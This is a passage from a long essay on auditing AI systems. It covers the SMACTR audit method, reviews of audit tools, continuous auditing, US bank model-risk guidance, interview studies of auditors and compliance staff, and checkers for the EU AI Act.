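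Finally, someone has to decide which changes call for new tests. The OCC framework suggests that banks reassess a use after a "material" change, which leaves the bank to define "material". The triage vendor could settle this in advance by running each update on a fixed set of cases and retesting fully if more than, say, 1% of the flags change. The hospital would need its own rule for changes in use, such as extending the tool from adults to children.

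### The 2020 method for internal audits

In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, combined many of these records into one method, SMACTR, which later work on AI auditing often cites. They took ideas from aviation, medical devices and finance. The method has five stages, after which the company using it follows up on the results.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
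| Scoping | Review the intended use and possible harms | From the product team: requirements and a statement of principles. From the auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | A map of the people involved, a system overview, interview findings and a review of past design records |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | From the auditors: a checklist. From the product team: model cards and datasheets |
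| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | From both: a plan to reduce the risks. From the auditors: a summary report, based on a file of the whole design history |

The paper follows two invented projects through these stages: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. In scoping, the auditors conclude that the booth could exclude or annoy customers, while errors by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or the separation of a family.

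During mapping, they begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. They identify that the booth could fail autistic people and people from cultures where smiling in formal photographs is less common. The datasheet then shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. Tests confirm that the booth works less well for some under-represented groups.

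In the reflection stage, the company could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, switch it off by default, ask customers for permission, and then launch the booth. The screening tool might be delayed or cancelled. Cancelling is still fairly cheap because the audit takes place before launch. Internal auditors can also look at training data and intermediate models that outsiders rarely see.

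The method gives an engineer a clear list of documents but no pass mark. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that a technical team will want to know how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups. They set no threshold themselves, but hope that people will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. The criteria come from the company's own principles, which may be undemanding. The auditors also share the company's interests, and Raji and colleagues admit that this makes independence difficult.

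The paper calls its procedure "validated", but its two examples are hypothetical. Although they explain well how the documents fit together, they are not evidence that auditors using SMACTR find more problems than a careful product team would without it.

### Which stages and people the tools serve

Companies that want help with a particular stage can choose from many published tools, such as questionnaires, software and guides. In a systematic review of these tools, Kuehnert and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus and found 1,313 different papers, 416 of which were relevant. They then excluded works that were purely conceptual, too narrow or vague about who should do what, which left 226 tools.

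Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. The reviewers were lenient about what counted as evidence, accepting hypothetical case studies and tests of a tool's code as well as real-world pilots. But they looked only at each tool's own documentation, so they would not have counted later tests by other people.

The 82 validated tools concentrate on the middle of a system's life. Many cover several stages, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

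| Phase | Stage | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Value proposition (is AI worth using?) | 17.1% |
| Design | Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Development | Data collection | 50.0% |
| Development | Data processing | 53.7% |
| Development | Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Development | Testing | 47.6% |
| Development | Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | Deployment | 23.2% |
| Deployment | Monitoring | 26.8% |

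The imbalance between groups of people is larger. Developers' work features in 78.0% of the validated tools and designers' work in 53.7%, but leaders' work in only 18.3%. End-users, such as the triage nurses, appear in 11.0%, and affected communities, such as the patients, in 9.8%. No validated tool helps end-users judge whether a proposed system is worth having, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps affected communities do so. Most tools for them concern monitoring, by which time the harm may already have happened.

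Some stages with few tools may not need more. A hospital's leaders can decide against a triage system in a meeting, while an engineer can hardly compare error rates across groups without software. The review also excluded tools with vague roles, so it may have left out some that leaders use. These explanations fit the shortage of monitoring tools less well, because monitoring is technical, continuous work.

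Only two validated tools, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover every stage, and both consist mostly of questions. A company that wants an end-to-end audit therefore has to combine tools that different people designed for different purposes, or try newer methods such as the assurance framework that Kim and colleagues piloted.

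### Why stages and sign-offs don't stay fixed

Real projects return to earlier stages. Monitoring might show that the triage tool does badly on elderly patients, so the team collects more data, retrains the model and perhaps redefines "urgent". Kuehnert and colleagues found that the boundaries between roles are also fluid, since developers often help to formulate the problem and validate the result. They propose a table that assigns responsibilities at each stage. This helps to show who should answer for what, but the auditor must also know which version of the system an answer concerns, because a design memo that was accurate when written may describe a target the team has since dropped.

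If the triage vendor builds its tool on another company's language model, the evidence an auditor needs is split between three organizations. The model's developer knows what was in the training data, the vendor knows how it adapted and tested the model, and the hospital knows what the nurses did with the output. An auditor at the hospital can run new tests but may not be able to find out whether the vendor's test cases were also in the training data, which would inflate the tool's score. The hospital has the most power to demand this evidence before it signs the contract.

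The system can also change after the audit even if the vendor changes nothing. If the language model's developer updates the model, the test results describe a system that no longer exists. The vendor can avoid this for a while by staying on the old version, if the developer allows it, but it will miss improvements and security fixes.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools, can also change in what they are permitted to do. If the hospital lets the triage system reserve beds as well as flag patients, the same model can do much more damage. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) gives the similar example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An audit's sign-off should therefore list an agent's permissions as well as its model version. *The Eticas AI Risk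 Taxonomy* (2026) argues that the major governance frameworks predate the deployment of such agents, which leaves a structural gap.

### Continuous auditing

One response is continuous auditing. Minkkinen and colleagues, cited in *Auditing of AI* (2024), define it as using an electronic system to check an AI system automatically against norms and standards in near real time. Waltersdorfer and colleagues designed AuditMAI as a blueprint for the necessary infrastructure.

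An AuditMAI audit has four steps, supported by four software services. First, the auditor takes a description of the AI system and a goal, such as fairness, and uses them to choose audit questions from a knowledge base, which also holds documentation standards, metrics and tools. Second, the auditor decides which records would answer the questions and sets up their collection. Third, software gathers the records while the AI system runs and combines them in a common format. Fourth, the auditor queries the records and reports the results. Another round can then start.

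The design grew out of two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits. Staff wanted to know whether each run had succeeded and how the model's average confidence changed over time. In the other, a platform held health data from several small companies, and auditors needed to check that the software had verified patients' consent before an analysis. Questions like these suit automation because a log can record the answers.

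Nobody had tested AuditMAI as a whole when the paper appeared. The researchers had built a prototype of part of it, called AuditBox, and left a comprehensive evaluation for later. They also warn that the choice of two projects, and their own involvement, may have biased the requirements. The design could plausibly make evidence easier to collect and help an auditor notice an update. A person would still have to decide whether 60% recall is enough, and a continuous system would keep applying a badly chosen metric until somebody noticed.

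### How banks validate models

Banks have faced many of these problems for longer. They use statistical models to decide on loans and estimate losses, and in 2011 US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms the date.

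Under the revised guidance, validators assess whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what really happened, and monitor it as customers and markets change. Validation generally takes place before the bank first uses the model. If an urgent need makes this impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

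Auditing a bank's models is considerably more settled than auditing AI systems. A bank usually keeps an inventory of its models, so an auditor knows what exists. Internal auditors generally check whether the validators did their work rigorously rather than repeat the validation. When a bank buys a model, it may never see the code or data, but it is expected to understand the design and compare the model's results with outcomes. Lending outcomes are also fairly clear, because borrowers either repay or don't. But a bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, much as the hospital may never hear about some of the patients its tool missed.

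The guidance remains ambiguous despite long experience. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the regulator had to correct misreadings of its guidance and confirm that small banks need not validate every model each year. The new guidance also contains no pass marks. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

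The revised guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", but its principles still apply to other AI models. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports the end of rigid rules for language models but says that removing a framework without replacing it is risky. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* notes that the agencies planned to request information about such models.

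Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. The OCC's framework followed on 4 November and is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. It recommends stricter controls where a failure would do more damage, but, as Morrison Foerster points out, it creates no enforceable requirements for banks. A bank's validators can therefore follow established guidance for a credit-scoring model, but they must still decide for themselves how much testing is enough for an agent that approves refunds.

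## What auditors, engineers and compliance staff report

The gaps that a close reading finds in audit frameworks might matter little in practice. A team with good records may complete a useful audit even if its criterion is vague, but it can't start one without data, however precise the criterion is. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have interviewed, surveyed or observed people who audit AI systems or prepare them for audits. Many of these people complained about unclear requirements, along with many other problems.

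### Auditors without settled tests

Schiff and colleagues contacted 100 AI auditors between April and August 2022 and interviewed the 34 who agreed, typically for about 45 minutes. The 34 worked for 23 organisations, of which 18 audited other companies and five audited their own systems. The researchers sorted the auditors' statements by topic. The most common difficulty was unclear or missing regulation, mentioned in 42 of the 161 passages about difficulties, or about a quarter.

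Regulation is unclear enough that one American auditor described having to tell a client who asked what to do, in effect, that the regulator didn't know either. Many auditors said they had no standard test even for bias, which they examined more often than most other issues. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it, and sort his company's systems into fair and unfair ones, but he dropped the plan after reading up on the subject.

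Several auditors built their own models to improve on the client's, then let the client choose between performance and fairness and set the threshold for passing. The recruitment firms that the ICO audited had similarly set their own thresholds.

Few of the auditors could say what made an audit successful. Some had never considered the question. Others named a finished report, a smaller gap between groups, or a client that acted on the recommendations. But even a very poor audit can produce a finished report, and whether the recommendations are followed depends mostly on the client. Auditors also changed their methods quickly. One said her team could not simply reuse its old metrics when it returned to a system after a year. If the metric changes between two audits, a better score doesn't show that the system has improved.

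These auditors mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks, most often the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. But they had no agreed way to turn these documents into tests, so many wrote their own frameworks, software and report templates.

A survey from the same period found this habit among nearly all auditors. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 7% said that their audits used a standardised framework and set of tools, while nearly everyone else used mostly custom-built methods. Other researchers sometimes cite this as 7% of 152 practitioners, but the question was about auditors' own practice and only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, so the 7% is three or four people.

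A custom method can suit a system better than a standard one. The main drawback is that it makes audits hard to compare. A customer choosing between two audited CV screeners cannot tell whether one vendor had the better product or the more lenient auditor. Custom methods still seem to be in use. In the more recent pilot by Kim and colleagues, participants described standards that were internal, improvised and different for each use.

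Practitioners disagree about whether regulation should define what an audit involves. In the survey, 47% of respondents wanted an explicit definition, and 53% preferred standards and guidelines without one. Liz O'Sullivan, who heads the audit firm Parity, feared that a law requiring audits without defining them would attract disingenuous businesses to supply them. Cathy O'Neil, who heads the audit firm ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

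### Vague guidance and the people who translate it

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports 27 interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of audit tools. The participants worked for technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and non-profits, mostly in North America. They included outsiders who investigate systems without the owner's help, a group that Schiff and colleagues hardly covered.

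Some participants found checklists and statements of principle too vague, and one at a large technology company said that many organisations don't know where to start. Others found the available templates too narrow because they dealt mainly with fairness. A government auditor had to assemble separate open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, which required already knowing what to look for. The same framework can be both too vague and too narrow if, for example, it lists seven properties that a system should have but offers a usable method for only one of them.

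An auditor at a civil society group separated the question of what an audit is for from the question of which metrics and benchmarks to use once there is a legal standard to aim at. The second question can stay unclear even after the first is settled. The auditor was nervous that lawmakers were already writing audits into policy while "What are we auditing for?" was still an open question.

Several participants also described a gap between engineers and the legal and compliance staff. With the triage tool from the earlier examples, a lawyer might ask whether accuracy is "appropriate" and an engineer might answer "94%". Both could think they had done their jobs, although nobody had asked about the 40 urgent patients the tool missed. Closing such gaps can take up much of an auditor's time. An American auditor told Schiff and colleagues that the real success of one project was making the data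 scientists explain themselves in terms that compliance staff and managers could understand.

One participant in the study by Ojewale and colleagues, who worked at a large technology company, suggested that regulators write guidance on three levels, "must, could, should". For the triage tool, they might look like this:

- **Must**, a legal minimum in non-technical language: the tool must not leave urgent patients waiting dangerously long.
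- **Should**, a precise and feasible way to comply: the tool finds at least 90% of urgent cases in a test on 500 of them, with two doctors deciding which cases are urgent.
- **Could**, best practice for those able to do more: the hospital also re-examines a random sample of unflagged patients every month.

This proposal would give the engineer a test to run and the lawyer a sentence to interpret, and it would connect the two. A company with an unusual product could still satisfy the "must" in another way. The AI Act and its harmonised standards already resemble the first two levels, although most of the standards are late. Somebody would still have to choose the 90%, and companies may treat the "should" as the most they have to do. The proposal was one person's preference, and the study did not test it.

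### An audit inside AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes a 12-month study of AstraZeneca, a drug maker with about 76,000 employees. The company published five principles for ethical AI in November 2020, and in late 2021 it hired a professional services firm to audit how well it had put them into practice. The researchers sat in on meetings and read working documents as well as interviewing 18 people, so they did not rely only on what people remembered and chose to mention.

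The auditors examined the company's overall governance of AI and then looked at selected projects in depth. They questioned managers and developers and reviewed sample documents. They did not inspect code or data sets, or test any model's outputs, which surprised some staff. One participant asked what the exercise had to do with AI. Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, roughly the equivalent of three or four people working full-time. About four more full-time staff had coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

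Most of the difficulties the researchers describe were organisational:

- AstraZeneca's business areas ran themselves and understood risk differently. Research staff thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts.
- After more than a year of work on the principles, parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document that explained how to comply with them.
- The principles called for inclusive training data, but for systems bought from suppliers neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see what the data were. One employee had asked a partner for access and failed to get it.

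The hardest part of classification was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors wanted a broad definition so that no risk was missed. Some managers and statisticians objected that this would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years, and one manager said his team did no AI, only large-scale analytics. The company gave up on an exact definition and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test run during ordinary data analysis.

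This solved the daily problem for managers, who could compare their own system with the list. But it didn't produce an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to pick the projects they examined in depth, and a department could offer its tidiest one.

Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties of auditing AI in a large company resemble those of corporate governance in general. The case only partly supports this, because the auditors didn't test any models and so avoided the most technical difficulties, such as choosing a metric or threshold. The criteria were also loose. On fairness, the company promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", and it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise. The auditors also asked staff open questions, including what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, so part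 of the audit consisted of looking for criteria.

The researchers consider these conversations the most fruitful part of the process, and they may well have improved the company's thinking, but they are a poor basis for a verdict. The researchers accept that an audit of processes cannot verify what a self-learning system will do in the world. AstraZeneca also paid for the studentship that supported Mökander's doctorate. He and Floridi disclose this and write frankly about the company's problems, but their study depended on access the company had granted.

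### Companies preparing for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, so newer studies can examine legal duties that already exist. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, mainly in Germany, half from industry and half from universities. They then surveyed 15 people in early 2026, most of whom worked on projects the Act affects.

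Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least rather important to their organisation or project, but only one reported that internal requirements were fully in place and monitored. The most common ways of checking compliance were AI tools used under controls and reviews with checklists, tables or wikis, each reported by six respondents. Nobody collected evidence automatically. Seven spent less than ten hours a month working out what the rules required and checking that their projects complied, though those who made a forecast expected that time to increase.

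In written answers, respondents said they were unsure what the Act's provisions meant for a concrete project. One wanted help extracting the requirements relevant to a given context, so as not to miss anything essential. Overlooking a whole requirement is harder to correct than misunderstanding a threshold, because the engineer has no test result that would reveal the mistake.

Other respondents knew the work mattered but had no time for it between deadlines. Interviewees from industry said staff often did AI Act work on a best-effort basis.

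*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which developers went through the Act's requirements. The developers already shared the goal of some requirements. They already met others in practice, so compliance only meant writing down what they did. The remaining requirements seemed to them to have little to do with product quality, either because they saw them as paperwork that competed for scarce time or because the legal meaning was unclear. Ambiguity was therefore a problem with particular requirements, not with the Act as a whole. Better wording would help with those requirements, but not with documentation duties that developers understand and consider a waste of time.

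For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed a broader group of staff. They spoke for an hour each with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whose jobs ranged from cybersecurity and data analysis to marketing and customer support. Eleven mentioned the lack of AI-specific standards, but only five mentioned confusion about the effects of the AI Act. Those five worked in marketing, customer support, cybersecurity, data analysis and online safety.

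Some participants also thought compliance was another department's responsibility. The Act makes the provider responsible but doesn't specify who within the provider has to do the work.

### How far the samples reach

Studies this small are good for showing that a problem exists and how it arises. If an auditor explains that she could not answer a client because the regulator had not decided, her account shows that unclear rules affected at least one audit, and how. Different research teams heard similar accounts from consultants, civil society groups, software developers and corporate staff on both sides of the Atlantic, which is fairly strong evidence that the problem is common.

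These studies can't show how common the problem is. Even in a random sample, a result of 11 out of 15 would be compatible with anything from about half to nine-tenths of the population, and these samples were not random. McCormack and colleagues and Ojewale and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were probably more interested in the Act than most. The samples include few companies that have never considered an audit or that tried one and gave up.

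The people interviewed have interests that may affect what they report. Consultants sell help with interpreting rules, so they mostly meet clients who are confused, and they profit from that confusion. Researchers can also influence the answers. Lai and colleagues were studying whether AI tools could help with compliance, and they presented their idea for such a tool to the interviewees, who may then have dwelt on problems it would solve.

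The interviews from 2022 are also dated. Schiff and colleagues finished theirs before ChatGPT was released and before the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 were final. An auditor's remark that everyone was waiting for regulation was true then, but the study isn't evidence that companies have no rules to audit against today. The newer studies suggest that part of the complaint survives in another form, since people who now have a law still struggle to apply it to a particular project. These studies took place before the standards bodies had adopted the first harmonised standard, so they can't show whether such standards will end the difficulty.

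### Whether unclear criteria are the main obstacle

A sceptic could accept all of these complaints and still think that ambiguity is a secondary problem. Perhaps audits fail mainly because companies lack records and skilled staff, refuse access or don't want to find anything. The 2025 interviews allow a rough comparison, because McCormack and colleagues list which participants raised each difficulty:

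| Difficulty | Participants who raised it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Rushed adoption of AI without proper attention to risk | 13 |
| No AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI | 11 |
| Departments that don't communicate | 10 |
| Unclear lines of responsibility | 10 |
| Having to take suppliers' compliance on trust | 10 |
| No tools for assessing AI systems | 8 |
| Too little time or money to test for bias and reduce it | 6 |
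| Confusion about the effects of the AI Act | 5 |
| Financial pressure on auditors to approve | 2 |

Missing standards are among the most frequently mentioned problems, but so are several problems that no standard would solve. The numbers show how often participants mentioned a problem, not how severe it is. Pressure on auditors, for example, could ruin an audit completely, but few participants were in a position to see it.

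**Poor records** are probably the strongest rival explanation. Auditors told Schiff and colleagues that clients often could not list their models, trace their data or find the people who had made important decisions. The auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to build basic documentation, and one in the UK said her clients were nowhere near ready for an audit. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) asked practitioners to work through imagined situations, including preparing for an audit. Participants generally understood what regulators expected. They could produce accuracy checks and some examples of bias tests, but many admitted they would struggle to document the whole path from data collection to deployment, and one could show only "what we tested last month".

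A more precise criterion would not have helped these teams. Suppose a regulator required the triage vendor to show 90% recall for every version released in the past year. That requirement is clear, but a vendor that had kept only last month's results could not prove it had met it. But unclear criteria can also lead to missing evidence later. Storing everything is expensive, so a company that doesn't know what an auditor will ask for has to guess which records to keep.

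Gathering evidence also costs money, even when the criterion is known. When Lai and colleagues asked about barriers to using data, nine of the 15 respondents chose cost and effort, seven chose poor labels, and seven chose thin coverage of subgroups. Some companies had plenty of customer data but could not reuse it for tests because of contracts, consent or data protection rules.

**Access** matters most to outsiders. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked the access they needed to data or technical details, while no first-party auditor did. Each group had at most 16 people, but the pattern is what one would expect. Access was also among the problems that participants mentioned most often to Ojewale and colleagues. A civil society auditor complained that companies tend to admit only people who will say nice things about the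 technology. Clearer criteria would do little for this auditor without a legal right to see the system.

**Expertise** complicates the comparison, because an inexperienced person may call a requirement vague when a specialist would know what to do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, counts more than 120 papers in which even practitioners assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise and training. This was the top challenge in several surveys, and fairness testing was particularly difficult. Some of the reported ambiguity therefore probably comes from a lack of training, which a company can fix without waiting for a regulator.

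But expertise doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by conflicting definitions of fairness. The Canadian auditor who wanted to sort systems into fair and unfair became less confident as he learned more. Training helps people carry out a test correctly and explain what it leaves out, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide which definition of fairness everyone else must accept.

**Incentives** affect whether many audits happen. The auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of auditing as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to look for discrimination, since a company that finds a problem may have to fix it or answer for it in court. Even clients willing to be audited often ignored the results, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Of 43 auditors,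 28 had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time. However, the survey's list of unmet needs covered only powers, access and reporting, so it can't show how auditors would have ranked clearer criteria.

Participants in the 2025 interviews described how incentives combine with ambiguous rules. According to McCormack and colleagues, staff bonuses could depend on certification, companies paid the auditors who certified them, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing anything official. The rules left people to judge how much documentation was enough. When staff and auditors both benefit from a pass, they have good reason to settle that question in the company's favour. A precise criterion, such as a numerical threshold, would make this harder because it leaves less room for argument than a word like "sufficient".

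Ambiguous rules can also give companies less reason to prepare. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that companies talked about AI ethics without giving it a budget because there was no well-defined regulation. If that is right, the lack of money and staff is partly a result of unclear rules, and clear rules would bring in some of both. But clear rules may not be enough without enforcement. Another auditor told them that the EU's data protection law had produced very little effort years after it passed.

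The main obstacle therefore depends on who is auditing and how far the audit has got. Incentives seem to matter most before an audit begins, and access matters most to outsiders examining a company against its will. Unclear criteria become the main difficulty once an auditor has a cooperative client, decent records and a model to test, and must judge whether the result is good enough. Relatively few companies seem to have reached that point, so clearer criteria alone would probably improve fewer audits than the complaints suggest. Setting them early would still help, because other companies could use them to decide which records to start keeping. None of these studies measured the difference in the best way, by comparing similar audits with vague and precise criteria. New York City's law on hiring tools, which prescribes the calculation, comes closest to a natural test.

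## Audit tools and automated compliance checkers

An engineer who cannot find a usable test in a framework may look for a tool that contains one. Audit tools range from checklists to software that calculates error rates for each group of people. A newer kind, the compliance checker, is an online tool that lists the legal obligations that may apply to a user's AI system. Both kinds could save the company with the CV screener a lot of work. But someone has to define a decision precisely before software can automate it, and the software needs data.

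### What the available tools are for

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed practitioners and collected publicly listed audit tools, including proprietary ones that companies advertise. They used theoretical sampling, in which the categories that emerge from early finds guide later searches. They sorted the tools into seven stages according to the part of the auditor's work each one supports, whereas Kuehnert and colleagues had sorted tools by the stage of an AI system's life.

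The latest version of their paper covers 435 tools. The first version, from February 2024, covered 390 and divided them like this:

| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems worth auditing and the harm they may do | AI Incident Database | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose principles and criteria, and document the system | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 184 |
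| Transparency infrastructure | Get data or test access through a channel the system's owner controls | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather data outside such channels | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | Fairlearn | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which visualises data sets | 2 |
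| Advocacy | Campaign for consequences | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 13 |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. A summary table in the same version has slightly higher numbers for most stages, but the pattern is the same. Nearly three-quarters of the entries set standards or measure performance.

The largest group, the 184 standards tools, is less useful to an engineer than its size suggests. Of these, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and 41 are checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% of the group include any code or data.

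A standard can also make weak practice look better than it is. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined five audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. All five could count as compliant with the relevant standard, ASB 018, although they fell short of its goals. The study warns that a standard designed to fit its users' current practices can legitimise them. It recommends more detail on responsibilities, minimum activities and the intermediate steps an audit needs.

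Performance tools do give the engineer a number. Of the 116 performance tools in the first version, 63 deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explaining a model's behaviour and 27 with fairness. Fairlearn, for example, could calculate the triage tool's recall for each patient group almost instantly once somebody had supplied labelled cases. The user would still have to choose a definition of fairness.

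The test cases that come with a tool may not suit the system either. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract based on the same survey, criticises evaluation tools because they often test in a single language and without context. Its author helped build benchmarks in six languages and found that language models' performance varied significantly between them. A hospital whose patients describe their symptoms in four languages would therefore learn little from a good score in English.

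It is less clear whether the shortage of communication tools matters. Two specialised tools may be enough, since an auditor can write a clear report in an ordinary word processor. But Ojewale and colleagues also found no register or other platform where auditors could publish their reports, so an employer choosing between CV screeners has no obvious place to check whether anyone has audited them. Practitioners also mentioned many barriers to acting on audit results that were unrelated to tools, above all a lack of funding.

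The counts also don't measure use or quality. A statement of principles that nobody reads and a software package that thousands of teams rely on each count as one tool.

New tools continue to appear. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public list called the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Additions in November 2026 included a toolkit for testing generative models and a data-protection checklist for companies in Qatar. Both would fall into the two stages that already have the most tools.

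### Why auditors adapt tools or build their own

Nearly all the auditors surveyed in 2022 relied mostly on custom methods, despite the hundreds of tools available. The interviews by Ojewale and colleagues suggest several reasons.

Systems differ too much for one ready-made tool to fit them all. One journalist said their team almost always had to build its own scrapers, programs that copy data from web pages. Templates exist, but they need customising, and scrapers break so often that maintaining them is a lot of work. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, built a platform from scratch so that volunteers could donate data from their browsing.

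Auditors also have to interpret data before any tool can process them. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to join them and which metrics they could support. In the CV company's database, for instance, "status 3" might mean that the software rejected an applicant, that a recruiter did, or that the applicant withdrew. The selection rate depends on which meaning is correct, and possibly only an employee remembers. The researchers found no tool designed for managing or processing data in AI audits, although several participants wanted one.

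Some auditors doubted the methods inside popular tools. The most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. For example, SHAP might attribute a large part of an applicant's low score to a career gap, but this doesn't show whether she would have passed without the gap or whether the company should have counted it against her. Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that such attributions are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is fair or helping people contest a decision. Official guidance still often suggests SHAP and similar tools.

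Auditors can't always inspect a method they doubt, because some tools are proprietary. The share was 22% across all tools, about 30% among performance tools, and 42% among tools for explaining models. Auditors who write their own software avoid this problem, but then everyone else has to trust their code. Several participants wanted auditors to publish their tools and data so that others could check them.

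### Why data access limits every tool

A tool can calculate a selection rate only from a record of who was selected. A company auditing itself can usually get that record, but an outside auditor must get it from the company or collect data independently, and both options have serious drawbacks.

**Access through the company** leaves the company in control. For-profit firms built 75% of the transparency tools in the survey, compared with 19% of the data-collection tools. Participants reported that companies often left out or only partly disclosed important details, such as how they sampled the data and which model version produced it. Auditors often have to explain in advance what they want to study, which gives the company a chance to prepare. Access can also become expensive, as when Reddit and Twitter began charging for their data.

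**Independent collection** gives the auditor more freedom but lets them answer fewer questions. An outsider could test whether an applicant's name matters by sending the CV screener pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name and comparing the results. This test can't show whether women pass at 80% of the men's rate, because the invented applicants are not a sample of the real ones. The government auditor also warned that artificial inputs may combine features in ways that real users never would.

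Collecting data without permission carries legal risks too. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that let people donate data. Facebook at first suggested that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the commission called the statement inaccurate. Auditors in the United States also worried about an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because they couldn't tell which methods would count as "unauthorized". One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch even one tool "insane".

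The same journalist thought that inside access could be a trap because companies show so little to the people they let in. The journalist thought that analysing a system's outputs from outside often revealed more, and that the outputs are what affect people. This approach seems right when the harm is visible in the outputs, as with a CV screener that rejects people with certain names. It works less well for the triage tool, because an auditor needs the hospital's records to find the patients it missed.

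One participant wanted the law to require a standard interface through which researchers could test online platforms with different user profiles and locations. This would probably help outside auditors more than another fairness package would, because many free packages already exist, but auditors often have no access to the systems they want to test.

### Compliance checkers for the EU's AI Act

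A company that audits its own system has fewer problems with access, but it may not know which legal duties apply. Compliance checkers are supposed to identify those duties within minutes. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) assessed these tools, which they searched for as a software developer might, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store for customised chatbots.

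Researchers found 45 compliance checkers and inspected them in September 2025. They kept 12 that were popular, open to the public, based on the final text of the law, and able to assess a system rather than just describe the rules. The European Commission runs one of the 12, and the others come from companies, non-profits, academics and an independent chatbot builder. One non-profit's checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

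Eight of the 12 checkers are questionnaires. In six of these, the next question depends on the user's last answer, while the other two have a fixed list. Two more checkers use a chat format, although one mostly follows a script. The last two are technical tools that analyse a model's documentation or test results.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, each meant to fall under a different part of the Act:

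- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- a provider of CV-screening software, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a customer-service chatbot, which has transparency duties
- a company that provides a general-purpose AI model
- a business that uses a spam filter, which is minimal-risk
- a model made only for research, which is outside the Act

They entered each scenario into each of the eight questionnaires and collected the resulting 48 reports. They left the other four checkers out of this part because their outputs were too different to compare.

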